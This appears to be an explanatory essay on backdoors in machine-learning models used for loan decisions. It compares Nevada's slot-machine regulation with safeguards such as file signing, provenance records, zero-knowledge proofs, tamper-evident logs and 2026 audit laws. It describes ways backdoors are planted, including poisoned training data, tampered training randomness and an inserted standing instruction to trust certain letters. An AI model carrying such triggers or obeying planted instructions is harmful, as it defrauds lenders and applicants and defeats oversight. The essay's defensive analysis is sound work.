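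Other recent work extends the theorem to larger models. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random weights and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Clean and backdoored versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell them apart. Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, theirs lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a cryptographic guarantee for modern image classifiers, including one built on the transformer design that language models use.

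Less is settled about language models. A 2024 construction covers them, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and it requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. The theorems therefore do not show that a backdoor in an ordinary language model must be undetectable, and scanners have found many backdoors that researchers planted. But nobody can prove that an ordinary language model has no backdoors.

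The lender could instead check how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The lender would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or generate them jointly with the supplier, because the white-box backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe require tampering only with those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps much less when the lender relies on the supplier to design the training program, as a lender without its own experts usually would.

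## How much of the casino system can be applied to learned models

A lender that cannot prove its model has no backdoors can still protect itself with the kinds of safeguards that Nevada applies to slot machines. Some of these work as well for a file of model weights as for the chip in a slot machine. Others work only if someone knows what the software should do or can tell how it works by reading it.

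### The conditions compared

| Condition | Slot machine | Learned model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Paytable and written rules | Exact requirements for some cases only | Partly transferable |
| Known odds | Calculated from reels and prizes | Estimated from past loans | Lost |
| Code review | A laboratory reads the control program | Nobody can read the weights of a large network | Lost, except for the program around the model |
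| Reference copy | Inspectors compare hashes | Inspectors can compare hashes | Transferable |
| Control of changes | The manufacturer describes every change | Retraining changes almost every weight | Partly transferable |
| Licensed people | Unsuitable firms and programmers lose the right to work | A law could do the same | Transferable |
| Field monitoring | Results arrive after every game | Defaults take months or years to appear | Partly transferable |
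| Withdrawal of approval | The Board's chair revokes it | A regulator could order a supplier to switch the model off | Transferable, unless the weights are public |

The biggest obstacle to applying the casino system to learned models is that nobody can calculate the correct odds in advance. A laboratory can work out that a paytable returns 85.9 percent before anyone plays. If a model gives an applicant an 8 percent chance of default, nobody can calculate whether that figure is right for her. An auditor can only test such predictions across many borrowers. If the model is right, about 80 of every 1,000 borrowers with this score should default, though the number would usually vary between 63 and 97 by chance. The auditor has to wait for the loans to run their course, and she never learns whether the applicants the lender refused would have defaulted.

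If a lender chooses a model small enough to read, an auditor can review it as casino regulators review code. The casino rules on changes are harder to apply. Nevada requires a prose description of each change, but the Board would learn almost nothing from an accurate description such as "retrained on June's loans". The auditor can instead run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 applications and examine every decision that differs. This shows how the update affects ordinary applicants, but it would almost certainly miss a new backdoor trigger.

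The casino rules about people can be applied to learned models, with one exception. The exception is the Nevada Gaming Control Board's requirement that every manufacturer employ or retain someone who understands the design and function of each of its machines and can answer the Board's questions. A supplier could name an engineer who knows how it trained a model, but that engineer often couldn't explain why the model refused a particular applicant. Vetting also has limits, since Ron Harris, who rigged slot machines, was one of the Board's own inspectors.

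Nevada's rules on withdrawal would suit a model that runs on a supplier's computers. A manufacturer that learns that an approved machine no longer complies must tell the Board within three business days, and a revocation stays in force while the manufacturer contests it. Switching off a hosted model would be quicker than visiting hundreds of casinos, but a lender using the model would need a replacement, such as its old written rule. If thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall them.

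### Signing the approved model

A hash shows that two files are the same but not who approved them. To show its approval, the supplier needs a digital signature. The supplier lists every file in the system with its hash, then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the supplier signed this list and that nobody has changed it since. A testing laboratory can add its own signature when it finishes testing. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models.

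The list has to cover more than the weights:

```
weights                       what the model learned
tokenizer                     how it splits text into pieces
standing instructions         text the lender adds to every request
settings                      approval cutoff, randomness, length limits
surrounding program           code that prepares letters and reads answers
```

A dishonest employee could leave the weights alone and add a line to the standing instructions telling the model to trust letters from a certain employer. Checking the weights would not expose this.

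The check is quick even for a very large model. At two bytes per weight, the 397 billion weights of the Qwen model take up 794 gigabytes, which a computer can hash in about 13 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The computer must also run the same files it checked, so an inspector needs some assurance about the checking program, as she does with a slot machine.

But these checks can't detect a backdoor that the supplier planted before the laboratory signed the list. The hash would match in each of the lender's branches, and every branch would have the backdoor. Signing exposes only later changes to the files.

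### Records of training

A provenance record documents how a model was made by listing the base model, the training program, the data, the random numbers used and the order of the steps, with a hash for each file. The supplier can also save copies of the weights at intervals during training. An auditor who has the data can then repeat the training for one interval, starting from the copy saved at its beginning, and compare her result with the copy saved at its end. Small differences are normal because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so she has to decide in advance how much difference to allow.

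The supplier can commit to the contents of its data without publishing them. It hashes each of the 50,000 loan records, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this step until a single value remains. Changing any record would change that value. To show later that a particular record was in the set, the supplier reveals the record and the 16 hashes needed to recompute the final value, and the other records stay private.

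Provenance records do not show whether training data have been poisoned. The 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor would appear in the records with correct hashes. The records help more after somebody discovers a problem. Nevada requires manufacturers to record each machine's serial number and who received it, so the Board can find every copy of a faulty machine. Similarly, a supplier that learned of a poisoned source could use its provenance records to find each model trained on that source.

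### Proving which model made a decision

An applicant who is refused by a rented model cannot hash its files, but cryptography can show her, without revealing the weights, that the approved model made the decision. The supplier first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents the supplier cannot change later.

```
commitment = hash(weights, cutoff, long random number)
```

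The supplier publishes this value when the regulator approves the model. The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the small three-weight formula could use only whole numbers from −10 to 10, there would be 9,261 possible sets of weights, and without the random number anyone could quickly hash them all to find the match.

The supplier then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else:

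- **Committed:** the weights and the cutoff, before any application arrives.
- **Proved:** the supplier knows weights and a cutoff that match the commitment, and the model, run with them on this application, gives this decision.
- **Revealed:** the commitment, the application, the decision and the proof. To keep the application from outsiders, the supplier can commit to that as well.

To build the proof, the supplier turns the model's calculation into a long list of simple equations, roughly one for each multiplication or addition. The method combines these equations using random numbers, and a single false equation almost certainly makes the combination fail, so the checker does not need to go through the whole list. The equations use whole numbers, so the supplier has to round the model's weights first, and the auditor should test the rounded model.

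The time a proof takes depends mostly on the size of the model. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a 1,029-node decision tree on 5,000 test cases in 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per case. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass of text through a language model with 13 billion weights. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a lender that received one application a minute would need about 15 machines running constantly. Newer systems are probably faster.

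Proving how a supplier trained the model takes far longer. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

A lender can save money by proving only the decisions that people dispute, since the commitment already fixes the model. But someone who received a fraudulent loan has no reason to dispute it, so a regulator should also choose some decisions at random for the lender to prove. A cheaper alternative is a processor that signs a statement of which files it loaded, though the applicant then has to trust the processor's maker instead of a mathematical proof.

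Such methods can establish that an organisation applied its announced rules consistently in every case, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They show how the US government could redesign its diversity visa lottery, which selects would-be immigrants at random, to have this property. A backdoored model can also have procedural regularity. If the approved weights contain a trigger and a thief uses it to get a loan, the supplier can still prove that the approved model made the decision.

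### Decision logs and limits on the output

A proof or a signature identifies the model, but investigating a complaint also requires a record of the case. Each entry in the lender's log should contain the time, the hash of the model and its settings, the application, the model's answer, the final decision and any change a person made. At one application a minute and 10 kilobytes an entry, a year's log would be only about 5 gigabytes, so the lender doesn't need to overwrite old entries as a slot machine does.

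Each log entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the lender sends the latest hash to its regulator each evening, it can't rewrite the previous day's entries without being caught. It could still write a false entry to begin with, so the auditor should rerun a sample of logged cases on the approved model. If she discovers a trigger, she can search the log for it, much as investigators reran old lottery drawings on Eddie Tipton's machine.

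Written limits can reduce the harm from a backdoor that nobody finds. The lender puts a short program between the model and the money:

```
refuse            if the applicant has a recent default
send to a person  if extracted income > 1.2 * average monthly deposits
send to a person  if the loan is more than 5,000
otherwise         use the model's answer
```

The deposits and default records must come directly from banks and credit agencies, because anything taken from the applicant's letter would pass through the model that may have a backdoor. If a trigger makes the model report an income of 9,000 for somebody whose deposits average 1,500, the second line stops the loan, but a false income of 1,800 would still get through. To steal 500,000 without human review, a thief would need at least 100 loans, and each loan would give somebody another chance to notice the fraud.

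An auditor can read this program and prove that it never approves a loan to a recent defaulter, whatever the model does. The program's limits don't help honest applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. Those applicants need the right to have a person decide again, preferably before that person sees the model's answer.

### What auditors may inspect under the 2026 measures

Several laws and promises from 2026 deal with outside checks on AI developers. Most cover how a company manages risk and don't specify whether anyone searches its models for backdoors.

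| Measure | Status | What auditors may inspect | Are backdoors in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Indirectly, through the security of unreleased weights |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary; criteria due by 2028 | Whatever the company agrees to show | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Whatever the company agrees to show | Not mentioned |
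| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding since August 2026 | The model, including source code | Possibly, as a systemic or security risk |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on each company's arrangements | No binding duty to look |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by two companies | Depends on each company's terms | Depends on those terms |

The strictest of the state laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. It requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor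 to work on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and has adequate internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move towards independent verification, though the auditor verifies a company's procedures more than its weights. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders, so an auditor could ask who was able to plant a backdoor, but the Act does not explicitly require her to look for one. Tampering with weights is a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or injury, so secretly altering a model to approve fraudulent loans would probably not qualify.

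Illinois's AI safety law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois does not approve models before release, so it has no approval to withdraw.

California has begun by setting up a way to approve auditors. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations or show it anything. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit done to the state's standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence. This gives companies some reason to pay for an audit.

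AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires each report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in her evidence or access. A reader would then know whether she had examined the weights or only the company's paperwork. Auditors must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, so a firm selling backdoor scans as part of such audits would have to say how it had tested its scanner. Most people who worked on a system for its owner in the past 12 months are barred from auditing it, a restriction similar to Nevada's rule for laboratory staff.

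The European Union's powers go further. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest equivalent to Nevada's power of revocation. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

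Under the same Act, software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, and its makers will have to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained models. This is closer to a duty to look for backdoors than any of the American measures. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

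The US government relies on developers' agreement. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. The supporting framework was confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a confidential review includes a search for backdoors.

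On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. Their value for finding backdoors depends on whether they can search the training data, inspect the weights and train the models themselves, since these kinds of access helped auditors in the blind games. It also depends on whether they can publish their findings without the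 company's permission.

### The case for licensing, and the case against

If models were licensed the way casino machines are, nobody could use one for certain decisions until a regulator had approved it. The best argument for this is that a regulator would have more bargaining power than a small lender. A supplier can refuse a small lender's request for the weights and training data, but Nevada can insist on a full inspection because manufacturers cannot sell in the state without approval. One thorough examination could also serve 200 lenders that use the same model, few of which could afford their own. And refused applicants, like players on a rigged video-poker machine, have little chance of discovering a fault themselves.

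Suppliers object that inspection would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer that companies may make such claims sincerely or to hide their failings, so regulators should treat the claims as open to challenge. They propose disclosing different information to different audiences. The public might see error rates, while only a regulator would see the code. A large difference in error rates between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut. If a lender's model misread incomes far more often for self-employed applicants than for employees, the lender would have to justify its secrecy. The approach seems right for accidental faults, but it would reveal less about a backdoor, which hardly affects any group's error rate.

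The time and money needed for approval are a more serious objection. A slot machine's program may stay the same for years, but a lender might retrain its model every month. It would then need 12 approvals a year, and if each took three months, it would always be using a model at least three months old. It could retrain less often, though that might hurt applicants as well as the lender if the economy changed suddenly. A large supplier can also spread the cost of approval over more customers than a small one. Illinois exempts small firms from audits to avoid burdening them, but the exemption probably covers many of the suppliers whose models decide loans.

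Approval can also give people false confidence. Under Nevada's regulation, approving a machine does not certify its safety, and SB 813 requires a public notice that the state does not endorse any AI system. Customers may not read such notices. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a related concern when she opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to an account on the website Citizen Portal, she called it premature because auditors had no objective standards, and warned that a register without them would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the evidence supports her on backdoors, because no existing scanner has a reliably measured detection rate for backdoors designed to evade it. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate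 standards are available".

Learned models are also harder to regulate because they can have so many uses. A slot machine plays a few known games, but a language model might both read loan letters and write software, and no single requirement covers both. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by licensing a use instead of a model. To get a licence for lending, a company would have to state exact requirements, use a readable rule for the final decision, sign its files, keep logs and accept unannounced inspections. An examiner could check all of that today. The licence should also state which searches for backdoors the examiner made and how reliable they were.

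Licensing by use would still leave gaps between regulators. If a bank, a hospital and a benefits office all rented the same backdoored model, three regulators might each examine one use, and none would be responsible for checking how the supplier trained it.
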